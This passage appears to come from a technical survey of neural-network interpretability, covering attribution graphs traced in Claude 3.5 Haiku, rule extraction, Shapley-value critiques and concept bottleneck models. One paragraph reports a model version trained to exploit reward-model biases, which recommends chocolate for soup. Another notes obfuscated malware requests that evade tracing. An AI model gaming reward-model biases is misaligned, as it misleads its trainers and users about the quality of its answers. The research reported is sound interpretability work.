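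Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the method keeps only the nodes and connections that most affect the output. Ameisen and colleagues measure the loss with a completeness score, roughly the share of influence on important nodes that comes from features rather than from errors or discarded nodes. For one prompt whose answer is an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 scored 0.58. A person then groups related features and labels the groups.

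### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have found the state and then its capital, or memorised a similar sentence.

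They found several features related to Texas and grouped them as "Texas", though each is more specific than that label. One responds to text about the state's law and government. Another group, "say a capital", makes the names of capital cities more likely as the next token. A third group, "say Austin", includes a feature that responds to landmarks in central Texas but mainly promotes the token "Austin".

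In the graph, the features for "Dallas" activate the "Texas" group, with some help from features for "state". In parallel, features for "capital" activate "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "say Austin", bypassing "Texas".

These findings describe the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them on the original model. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged. The model then named other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%, according to the figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

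The most informative test replaced the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and activated "California". The most likely answer changed from Austin (98%) to Sacramento (97%). They did the same with other places:

| Features activated in place of "Texas" | Multiplier | Most likely answer | Probability |
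|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain these results. The rest of the circuit evidently takes whatever place the intermediate features represent and finds its capital. The explanation also includes "Texas", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so no attribution score for the prompt could include it.

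The tests are weaker evidence of how much the two-step route contributed in the normal run. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that this route operates alongside the shortcut. Activations multiplied by −2 or 8 may be far outside their usual range, and Ameisen and colleagues report that they typically tried interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Some of the predicted changes in other features follow automatically from how the intervention works, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output.

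### Traces with less tidy results

Ameisen and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of paths estimates the approximate size of the sum, and another computes the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final digit 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the approximate size but added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The separation into two kinds of path seems right, though the account isn't precise enough to predict every result.

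In another case, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model planned ahead, though they had expected it not to. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed them.

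The size of a connection can also be a poor guide to whether it matters. One version of the model had been trained to satisfy known biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One of these biases favoured chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong. Asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, this answer came mostly from features for ordinary recipe contexts, and only weakly from features representing the biases. But suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". When two answers are close, a small contribution can decide between them, so someone who kept only the strongest paths would have missed this cause.

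### How often it works and what it costs

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nobody outside the team can check that figure, because they used their own judgement of what was satisfying. The cases they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The imitation was also less accurate for the commercial model. With 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, it had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model.

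Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the graphs describe the original computation by making the same changes to features in the original research model and in the corrected imitation. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The discrepancies grew considerably with each further layer. In a separate test, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. Single connections between nearby layers are therefore more trustworthy than long chains. The Dallas tests could succeed despite these discrepancies because they changed whole groups of features and mainly checked whether the effects went in the expected direction.

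Training the transcoder takes more computing than any other step. For Google's open Gemma 2 models, Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter version and 3,844 hours, or 160 days, for the 9-billion-parameter version. The second estimate also assumes more features and more training text. Developers train the transcoder once per model and can divide the work among many chips.

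Reading the graphs takes time for every new question. According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced person can often spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting further tests. But each graph explains only one token, so at that rate a 100-token answer would take 100 to 200 hours.

Other groups can now try the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces the graphs for popular open models. People can explore the graphs on the website Neuronpedia, which has also published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

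### What the graphs leave out

The largest omission is attention. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph can show which information moved between tokens but not why. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because that word had followed the earlier "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but left out the step in which the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found features that seem to mark the correct option only when they investigated further.

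Two later methods address this gap. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, which identifies the signals that cause the model to attend from one token to another. ACC++ needs only one run of the model and does not rely on an imitation of it.

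Graphs also tend to show only active features, but the output can depend on inactive ones too. When only x1 is on in the small network, the active path runs from x1 through h1 to the output. This path doesn't include h2, yet the output is 1 only because h2 is inactive. Turning x2 on would activate h2 and lower the output to 0. When a real model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is asked about a person, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, one has to notice that the "can't answer" features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Someone who doesn't know which comparison to make would have millions of inactive features to search.

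Error nodes are a more serious problem when the input is unusual. In one test, a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Attempts to misuse a model often involve unusual inputs like this one, so Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their method finds nothing wrong with a model, that is only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

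Finally, a transcoder may divide concepts more finely than a person would. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Larger transcoders produced narrower features. Grouping the features by hand makes the graph easier to read, but it gives whoever does it some influence over the explanation.

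### Do the features belong to the network?

If SAE features are the units a network really uses, they should be good for detecting and changing what it represents. Ameisen and colleagues cite studies in which SAEs did poorly at both. The usual alternative for detection is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations to recognise one chosen property, such as whether a text is in French. Probes take much less compute than SAEs.

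Lindsey and colleagues reply that a probe can only test an idea that someone already has. They expected the model to improvise its rhymes, so they would have had little reason to build a probe for planned words at the line break. Sawant and Krejčí add that finding information in a layer doesn't show how the model uses it, so a successful probe doesn't provide a circuit either. These are good reasons to use SAEs and transcoders for exploration, but they don't show that the features are the network's own units, which is why interventions in the original model matter so much.

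### Several circuits for one behaviour

Interventions may still support more than one explanation of the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations that fit a single circuit. More than one algorithm also passed their tests of causal agreement with the same network, and the same algorithm could match different parts of it. The XOR experiments of Theiss and colleagues had shown that separately trained networks can solve one task in different ways, whereas these competing explanations all describe a single network.

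It is easy to construct an example. Take a network that contains both the counting and the comparing neurons and averages their results:

output = ½(h1 − 2·h2) + ½(k1 + k2)

Suppose the answer is "yes" whenever the output is above ¼. If we delete the comparing neurons, the output is ½ when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so all four answers stay the same. Deleting the counting neurons instead has the same result. Either half alone reproduces the behaviour, so neither is necessary. One researcher could report that the network counts and another that it compares, each with experiments to support the claim.

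In this case, reporting both halves resolves the conflict. Such cases may be common, since Lindsey and colleagues found several paths operating in parallel for almost every prompt they examined. But listing all the circuits wouldn't show which interpretation of a single circuit is right.

Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria. More tests can help. The patching experiment on h1, for instance, ruled out the "at least one" reading, which had matched every output. Nobody can list all the candidate explanations for a network as large as a language model, so it is unknown whether enough tests would leave only one.

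People may not need a unique explanation if the remaining candidates all give the same answer to their question. In the combined network, both halves correctly predict that if only x1 is on, turning it off changes the answer to "no". They disagree when both inputs are ½. The full network then outputs ½, so the answer is "yes", as the counting half predicts, but the comparing half alone would give "no".

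### Circuits made of the network's own neurons

Building circuits directly from neurons would avoid the errors transcoders introduce when they approximate the network, as well as the work of training them. Ameisen and colleagues tested neuron circuits for comparison, ignoring activations below a chosen threshold. Transcoders did substantially better on their measures of interpretability and accuracy, but the researchers still expected neuron graphs to yield plenty of insights. Their comparison predates both Transluce's work on neuron circuits and Cammarata's essay.

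Choosing between neurons and transcoder features partly means trading accuracy against length. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has about 235 active features per token, far fewer than the 286,000 neurons that inneratom-ai had to keep in the largest Gemma 3 model. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the models differ and the transcoder reproduces its model much less accurately than the kept neurons reproduce theirs. Intervening on a neuron also changes something that certainly exists in the original network, whereas a transcoder feature may exist only in the transcoder's imitation of it.

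## Can a trained network be restated as rules?

It may be easier to write rules that give the same answers as a network than to trace the steps inside it, though the network may not work by those rules. For the small XOR network, a rule read off the truth table is to output 1 if exactly one input is on. The rule and the network agree on all four rows, so the rule's fidelity (the share of inputs on which the two agree) is 100%.

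This method needs a table of every possible input, and each extra on/off input doubles the number of rows. Twenty inputs give about a million rows. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, with each pixel black or white, has 784 inputs, so the number of rows is 237 digits long.

A short rule can describe a very long table of inputs and outputs, as "exactly one pixel is on" does, but most tables have no short rule. With 100 different characters, there are 10^2,000 possible texts of 1,000 characters. The number of ways to fill in the output column for just 20 on/off inputs has more than 315,000 digits, so hardly any of those tables has a rule that fits in 1,000 characters. Trained networks aren't random tables, and some may be close to a short rule, but most extraction methods produce only an approximation.

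### Fitting a tree to the network's answers

One approach treats the network as a black box and fits a readable model, called a surrogate, to its outputs. A common choice is a decision tree, which applies a series of yes/no tests to the input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an influential method of this kind.

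TREPAN first relabels every training example with the network's answer. It then builds a decision tree one question at a time, each time extending the branch with the most room for improvement. It scores each branch by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. If 5% of inputs reach a branch and the two disagree on half of them, the branch scores 0.025. TREPAN would extend it before a branch that 20% of inputs reach and where the two disagree on a tenth, which scores 0.02.

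Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of examples in the lower branches. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that belong in a branch and having the network label them, so it has at least 1,000 examples for choosing each test. A test can also check whether at least m of n conditions are true. For XOR, a tree could test whether at least one input is on and then whether both are.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 neurons, and limited the trees to 15 questions. They compared the results with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data.

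| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

These are good results for such small trees, but a tree with 86% fidelity can still fail to reproduce most of the network's mistakes. The promoter task has only two possible answers, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. The network was wrong on 9.4% of examples, the tree was wrong on 12.4%, and they disagreed on 14.3%. Both were therefore wrong on only 3.75%, which means the tree reproduced about 40% of the network's mistakes. For heart disease, the same calculation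 gives 90%. An engineer trying to find out why the network got a promoter example wrong would usually find that the tree had classified it correctly.

TREPAN also can't distinguish the counting version of the XOR network from the comparing version, because both produce the same output for every combination of on/off inputs. A tree that tests whether at least one input is on, and then whether both are, resembles the counting network, but TREPAN could just as well have extracted it from the comparing one.

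### Using the tree instead of the network

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) train a decision tree on a mixture of the true labels and a network's predictions. They then use the tree to make the decisions, which avoids the question of whether it describes the network. They write that the tree mimics the network's function but "works in a completely different way". At each question in the tree, a weighted sum of all the pixels determines the probability of going left or right, and each branch ends in a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits.

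On handwritten digits, the network was 99.21% accurate. A tree trained on the true labels alone reached 94.45%, and one that also learned from the network reached 96.76%. Frosst and Hinton don't report the second tree's fidelity to the network, but these accuracies imply that it was between 96.0% and 97.5%. Learning from networks closed less of the accuracy gap when the task was to recognise capital letters from numerical measurements. The tree improved from 78.0% to 81.0%, while the group of networks it learned from scored 95.9%.

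An explanation from this tree is faithful by construction, but it isn't very short. A path through the digit tree has eight questions, each with 784 pixel weights, so one decision involves 6,272 weights. People can view each question's weights as a picture, and some of these pictures are easy to interpret. For example, one question in a smaller tree separates 3s from 8s by checking the two areas where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8.

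### Rules that match exactly

We can do better than an approximation by looking inside the network. Once we know which ReLU neurons are active, the network reduces to a linear formula. For inputs between 0 and 1, the counting network outputs exactly x1 + x2 if that sum is at most 1, and 2 minus the sum otherwise. The comparing network subtracts the smaller input from the larger. Unlike the truth table, these rules show that the two networks are different.

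*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) applies this idea to networks that control machines. The difficulty is size. Each neuron can be active or inactive, so forty neurons have about a trillion combinations, although many of them may be impossible for any real input.

Finding the best decision tree from data alone is computationally hard, but *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) proves that one can extract a tree efficiently from a network if the network's activations already encode the tree's intermediate steps. This requires that a linear formula applied to the activations can determine whether an input has reached a given branch. Ordinary training does not guarantee that a network meets this condition.

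### Turning units into on/off facts

Another way to use the inside of a network is to turn its units into facts that rules can refer to. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) does this for convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. Each unit, called a kernel, applies one small table of weights to every patch of the image and produces a grid of activations.

NeSyFOLD runs every training image through the network and measures the overall magnitude of the grid of values that each kernel in the last convolutional layer produces. It sets each kernel's threshold at 0.6 times its average magnitude plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. If a kernel's average is 10 and its standard deviation is 4, the threshold is 8.8. Magnitudes above the threshold become 1, and the rest become 0. A rule-learning program takes the resulting table and each image's class and produces an ordered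 list of rules with exceptions, such as "it flies if it is a bird and not a penguin". To classify a new image, the system computes the same on/off values and applies the first rule that fits. The rules replace all the layers after the last convolutional layer.

This worked well for telling bathrooms from bedrooms but badly for telling apart ten kinds of room, where the rules disagreed with the network slightly more often than they agreed. Padalkar and colleagues blame the conversion to on/off values, which discards how strongly each kernel responded. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the network to produce values already close to 0 or 1. The table compares the best 2024 version with the best 2025 version. Size is the total number of conditions in the rules.

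| Images | Network accuracy (2024) | Rule accuracy, 2024 / 2025 | Fidelity, 2024 / 2025 | Size, 2024 / 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 92% / 98% | 93% / 98% | 12 / 5 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 86% / 95% | 87% / 95% | 16 / 7 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 67% / 75% | 70% / 75% | 30 / 8 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 44% / 61% | 49% / 63% | 65 / 29 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 85% / 95% | 85% / 95% | 99 / 43 |

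The improvement is large, but it comes from changing the network, so anyone using the 2025 method to explain a network already in use would have to retrain that network first.

The 2025 experiments also show that accurate rules need not describe the network they came from. In one version, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues trained the kernels to respond to particular classes but did not train the network to classify images. On average, the network was right 26% of the time, no better than guessing on these datasets. The extracted rules were right 79% of the time, but their fidelity was 24%. The rule learner used information in the kernels that the network had not learned to use.

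Padalkar and Gupta (2025) extended the approach to transformers in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*. They replaced the final layer with 128 new units, retrained the model, and extracted rules with an average of about 12 conditions. The rules averaged 98% accuracy, compared with 93% for an ordinary transformer. This doesn't show that rules made the model more accurate, because the retrained model also had a different training objective. Padalkar and Gupta don't report fidelity, and it isn't clear what the rules should be faithful to, since they make the final decision.

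### Where the names in the rules come from

At first, the rules refer to kernels by number, as in "bathroom if 54 and not 3". To name a kernel, NeSyFOLD takes the ten images that activate it most and finds the region in each where its activations are strongest. People have already marked which pixels in these images belong to a bed, a wall and so on. Each object's score is its share of that region, added up over the images. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, the kernel may get the name "cabinets1_door1". This method favours large objects, since a wall can fill most of the region even if the kernel responds to something small in front of it.

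The names make the rules readable, but they can be badly wrong. In the transformer's rules for ten kinds of room, one classifies an image as a home office if it contains "bed1". This rule comes after one that assigns images with "bed1" but not "bed2" to "bedroom", so an image with both kinds of bed can be classified as a home office. Another rule identifies kitchens by "floor". Together, the rules are 94% accurate on these images, so the units evidently carry useful information, but their names don't accurately describe it. Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some names are misleading and recommend checking the highlighted images by hand.

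Even a name that fits a unit's strongest examples can be too narrow. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) tested such names on new images. The unit labelled "pillow" was active for 98% of images of pillows, but also for 61% of other images. If one image in 20 contained a pillow, fewer than 8% of the images that activated the unit would contain one.

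The rules also start from the last convolutional layer, so they don't explain how the network detected a bed. *ERIC* (2020), an earlier system that NeSyFOLD builds on, included more layers, but its accuracy fell and the size of its rules grew exponentially as it added them.

The trade-off between rule length and accuracy persists in more recent work. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026) extracts rules from a model that predicts the next event in a sequence, simplifies them, puts them back into the model and retrains its output layer. The shorter rules raised accuracy on some datasets and lowered it on others.

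### Inputs that guarantee the answer

Both kinds of extraction described above can misdescribe a particular decision. Logic-based methods instead look for a set of inputs whose values guarantee the network's answer, whatever values the other inputs take. If no input can be left out of the set without losing that guarantee, researchers call it a sufficient reason or an abductive explanation. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) notes that each such explanation can be written as a rule. For the last row of the XOR table, the rule is "if x1 and x2 are both on, the output is 0". Neither input is enough alone, because switching off the other would change the answer.

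To find a sufficient reason, one first translates the network into logical constraints. These encode the two cases for each ReLU neuron, which passes on its total if positive and otherwise outputs zero. A program called a solver then searches for values of the free inputs that would change the answer. If it proves that none exist, the fixed inputs are sufficient. One can start with all inputs fixed and try freeing each in turn, fixing it again if the guarantee fails. For an image of a digit with 784 pixels, this takes 784 searches. The resulting set contains no unnecessary pixel, but freeing the pixels in a different order might lead to a smaller set.

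The guarantee applies to the network itself, so there is no fidelity to measure. Sufficient reasons also exclude inputs that don't affect the network's output. In the earlier example, where a third input x3 always equals x1, conditional Shapley values gave x3 some credit, but x3 appears in no sufficient reason. This is only because the solver includes cases where x3 differs from x1, which never occur in the data. If we restrict the solver to realistic cases, "x2 and x3" also becomes a sufficient reason.

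For photographs, the guarantee may be too strict. If half the picture can vary, the network's answer has to stay the same whatever appears there, including a clear image of something else. A set of pixels that meets this standard may cover most of the photograph and explain very little.

### The case against Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva used sufficient reasons to criticize the Shapley values behind SHAP. They call an input relevant if it appears in at least one sufficient reason for the decision. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes an equivalent test: an input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values could be changed to get a different answer. They argue that an irrelevant input should score zero and a relevant one shouldn't, and that Shapley values violate both requirements. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*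 (2023) presents a classifier in which an irrelevant input has the largest absolute score.

A model with two on/off inputs is enough to show the problem:

| x1 | x2 | output |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 |
| on | off | 1 |
| off | on | 0 |
| off | off | 4 |

When both inputs are on, the output is 1 because x1 is on, and x2 makes no difference, so the only sufficient reason is x1. Shapley values are calculated by averaging over absent inputs. With both inputs absent, the average output is 1.5. Learning x1 first lowers it to 1, a change of −0.5. Learning x2 first lowers it to 0.5, and learning x1 after that raises it to 1, a change of +0.5. The two changes for x1 cancel out, so x1 scores 0. The changes for x2 are −1 and 0, so x2 scores −0.5, even though it has no effect on the output when x1 is on.

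*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that Shapley values for explainability, and any tools based on them, are "fundamentally flawed". The scores seem correct as a way to divide the difference between this output and the average, and x2 affects the average because it matters when x1 is off. But this doesn't help a user who takes a score of 0 to mean that x1 had no influence on the decision.

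The example also depends on the unusual output of 4. If that output were 1, x1 would score 0.375 and x2 would score −0.125. The irrelevant input would still receive a nonzero score, but the ranking would be right. So a counterexample doesn't show how often the scores mislead people in practice. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) also reports misleading scores for some publicly available classifiers, though it leaves versions with a fixed baseline to future work. A baseline doesn't solve the problem in the example above, where x1 scores −1 and x2 scores −2 if absent inputs count as off.

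The flaw is in the choice of what to divide among the inputs, not in Shapley's formula. Suppose a set of inputs is worth 1 if it guarantees the answer and 0 otherwise. The formula then gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* mentions proposals to combine Shapley values with sufficient reasons. This would rank the relevant inputs, which sufficient reasons alone don't do.

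### How hard these reasons are to find

Proving a guarantee about a network can take a lot of computing time. Neuron h2 in the small network computes "x1 and x2" for on/off inputs, and a similar neuron can compute "not", so networks can represent any logical formula. Checking whether a network outputs 0 for every input then means checking whether a formula can ever be true, and every known method for this takes exponential time in the worst case. A hundred ReLU neurons have about 10^30 on/off combinations, though solvers can often rule out most of them without checking each one.

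Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a ReLU network's decision is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than checking a single set. The problem can be solved quickly for a single linear formula, but it is NP-complete even for decision trees, so short reasons can be hard to find in models that people consider readable.

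Early demonstrations used small networks. In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva computed sufficient reasons for networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Later methods, such as VeriX in 2023, handle larger image classifiers by guaranteeing the answer only against small changes to the pixels outside the reason. This limit also excludes cases where someone pastes another object into the picture, but the reason is then not guaranteed to hold whatever the rest of the image shows. These networks are still far smaller than a language model with billions of weights.

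### Formulas and programs

Short mathematical formulas are another readable form. Symbolic regression searches for one that fits a set of numbers. In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues trained networks on simulated particles and designed them so that a separate part calculated the effect of one particle on another. They then fitted formulas to that part instead of the whole network, and recovered known force laws. In a simulation of dark matter, the same method produced a new formula that was more accurate than the network on data unlike the training examples.

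That result suggests the formula captured something real about the simulation, but it also means the formula and the network differ. That difference is an advantage for a physicist but a defect for an auditor who has to explain what the network did.

Program extraction has worked for small networks that run simple algorithms. In 2024, Michaud and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 62 tasks, such as adding binary numbers. These networks read a sequence step by step and carry a list of numbers from one step to the next. The team's method converted those numbers into bits or integers and searched for a program that updated them in the same way. It produced working Python code for 32 of the tasks. Because the program has to match the network's internal updates, it is better evidence of how the network computes its answers than a decision tree fitted only to those answers.

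All these successes involved problems that a short formula or program could solve. Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons and clowns suggests that there may be no such formula or program for recognising everyday photographs.

### When a summary is enough

The main objection to extracted rules is that they may summarise what a network does without describing how it does it. Rudin made this objection to ProPublica's simpler model of COMPAS. Even rules with high fidelity can have this problem, as the counting and comparing networks show.

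Whether this matters depends on how the rules will be used. If the rules make the decision, as in Frosst and Hinton's tree, they don't need to describe the original network. A summary is enough to predict how a network will usually behave on familiar inputs, if the summary's fidelity is high for the group of cases in question. At an overall fidelity of 94%, the rules give a different answer from the network in 60 of every 1,000 cases, and all 60 could come from one small group of patients. A suspicious rule, like a suspicious attribution score, can be useful even if it is wrong, because it can prompt a test.

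A summary isn't enough to repair a network or predict its behaviour on unusual inputs. A surrogate fitted to ordinary inputs could diverge from its network on altered ones, as D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers diverged from one another. A summary can also become inaccurate. Stan and colleagues list "surrogate drift" as a typical pitfall, and a developer who retrains the network would have to measure the old rules' fidelity again.

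A rejected loan applicant needs more than a rule that usually matches the lender's model. If the rule gives the reason as "income below 30,000" but the network relied on something else, the applicant could earn more and be rejected again. A sufficient reason would at least be true of the network, but it identifies the facts that were enough for the rejection, not a change that would lead to approval. To find such a change, someone has to alter the applicant's details and run the network again.

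## What is gained by making a network decide through named concepts?

Padalkar and Gupta's rules identified home offices by a "bed" because the units were named only after the network had learned them. In a concept bottleneck, developers choose the concepts first, train one unit to match each of them, and let the network reach its decision only through those units. If this works, the reasons for a decision are a list of things people have words for. Someone who disagrees with an item on the list can change it and see whether the decision changes.

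### From input to concepts to decision

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, turns an input x into a list of concept scores, and the second, f, turns those scores into a decision, so the output is f(g(x)). Some image classifiers worked this way before 2010, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea and gave it its current name. They resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit per concept, and train the network on examples labelled with both the concepts and the right answer. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

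Σ [ L(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L(gⱼ(x), cⱼ) ]

Here y is the correct answer, cⱼ is the true value of concept j, and L measures error. The outer sum covers the training examples, and λ sets how much concept errors count relative to answer errors. Developers can also train g separately to predict the concepts, and train f on either g's scores (sequential training) or the true concepts (independent training).

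Suppose a model grades arthritis in a knee X-ray from 0 to 3, using three concepts that are each scored on the same scale. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed joint space | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bone spurs | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hardened bone | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Severity | | | 1.6 | 0.7 |

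The model's severity of 1.6, which rounds to grade 2, comes mostly from its score for bone spurs. A radiologist who recognises the "spurs" as a flaw in the image can set that score to 0. The severity then falls to 0.7, which rounds to grade 1.

The example also shows the effect of λ. If the true grade is 1 and the other two concept scores are right, the squared error is 0.36 for the answer and 9 for the spurs. The spur error dominates the loss when λ = 1 but adds only 0.09 when λ = 0.01, so training then puts little weight on correcting it.

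Correcting a concept score changes a value inside the model, not the patient's knee. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might predict arthritis well without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling score could then improve the prediction, even though treating the swelling wouldn't cure the arthritis.

### The first results

Koh and colleagues tested the method on knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had graded, and on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The knee figures are root-mean-square errors on a scale from 0 to 3.

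| Model | Knee X-rays, error | Birds, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 80.1% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 75.7% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 76.0% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. It also identified concepts more accurately than linear probes applied to an ordinary network after training. On the birds, the probes got 9% of the concept labels wrong, compared with 3% for the bottlenecks.

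To test corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced the model's concept scores with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This simulation doesn't show that a radiologist working with the model would do as well.

Corrections didn't always help. For a knee model trained with λ = 0.01, they slightly increased the error, because its scores no longer quite matched the concepts they were named after. On the birds, corrections improved every version except the joint one, which was the most accurate version before any corrections. A variant of the joint model that responded better to corrections was only 77.6% accurate. A developer may therefore have to choose between a model that is more accurate on its own and one that people can correct.

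The bottleneck also helped when the training data were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network was 37.3% accurate, compared with 51.8% for the joint bottleneck. Several species share each concept, so a concept such as "red wing" appears against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it.

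### Where the concepts come from

Koh and colleagues needed concept labels for their training examples, and these labels take a lot of work to collect. Later methods use a language model to list concepts for each class and other models to label the images. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) warns that this saves labour but can introduce those models' errors. For pictures of skin lesions, the suggested concepts have included "warm to the touch", which a photograph cannot show.

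De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, take the concepts from the network itself. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a finished image classifier and show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate each feature and ten that don't. GPT-4.1 names the feature, then labels up to 1,000 images by whether the named concept is present. The researchers train a new concept layer on these labels instead of using the autoencoder's features directly, because a name is only a guess at what a feature responds to. A linear layer on top then makes the decision. At 16 cents per concept for naming and labelling, the 2,648 concepts for the ImageNet photographs would cost about $420.

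In one example, the model misclassified a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero corrected the answer. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a similar method that also uses a language model to discard concepts that only describe the background.

*Chat-CBM* (2025) instead uses a language model as the decision layer, which reads the concepts' names and scores. Users can then add or remove concepts as well as correct them. However, the language model is also an opaque network, so the second step is no longer a readable sum, as it is in a linear model.

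### When the scores carry more than their names say

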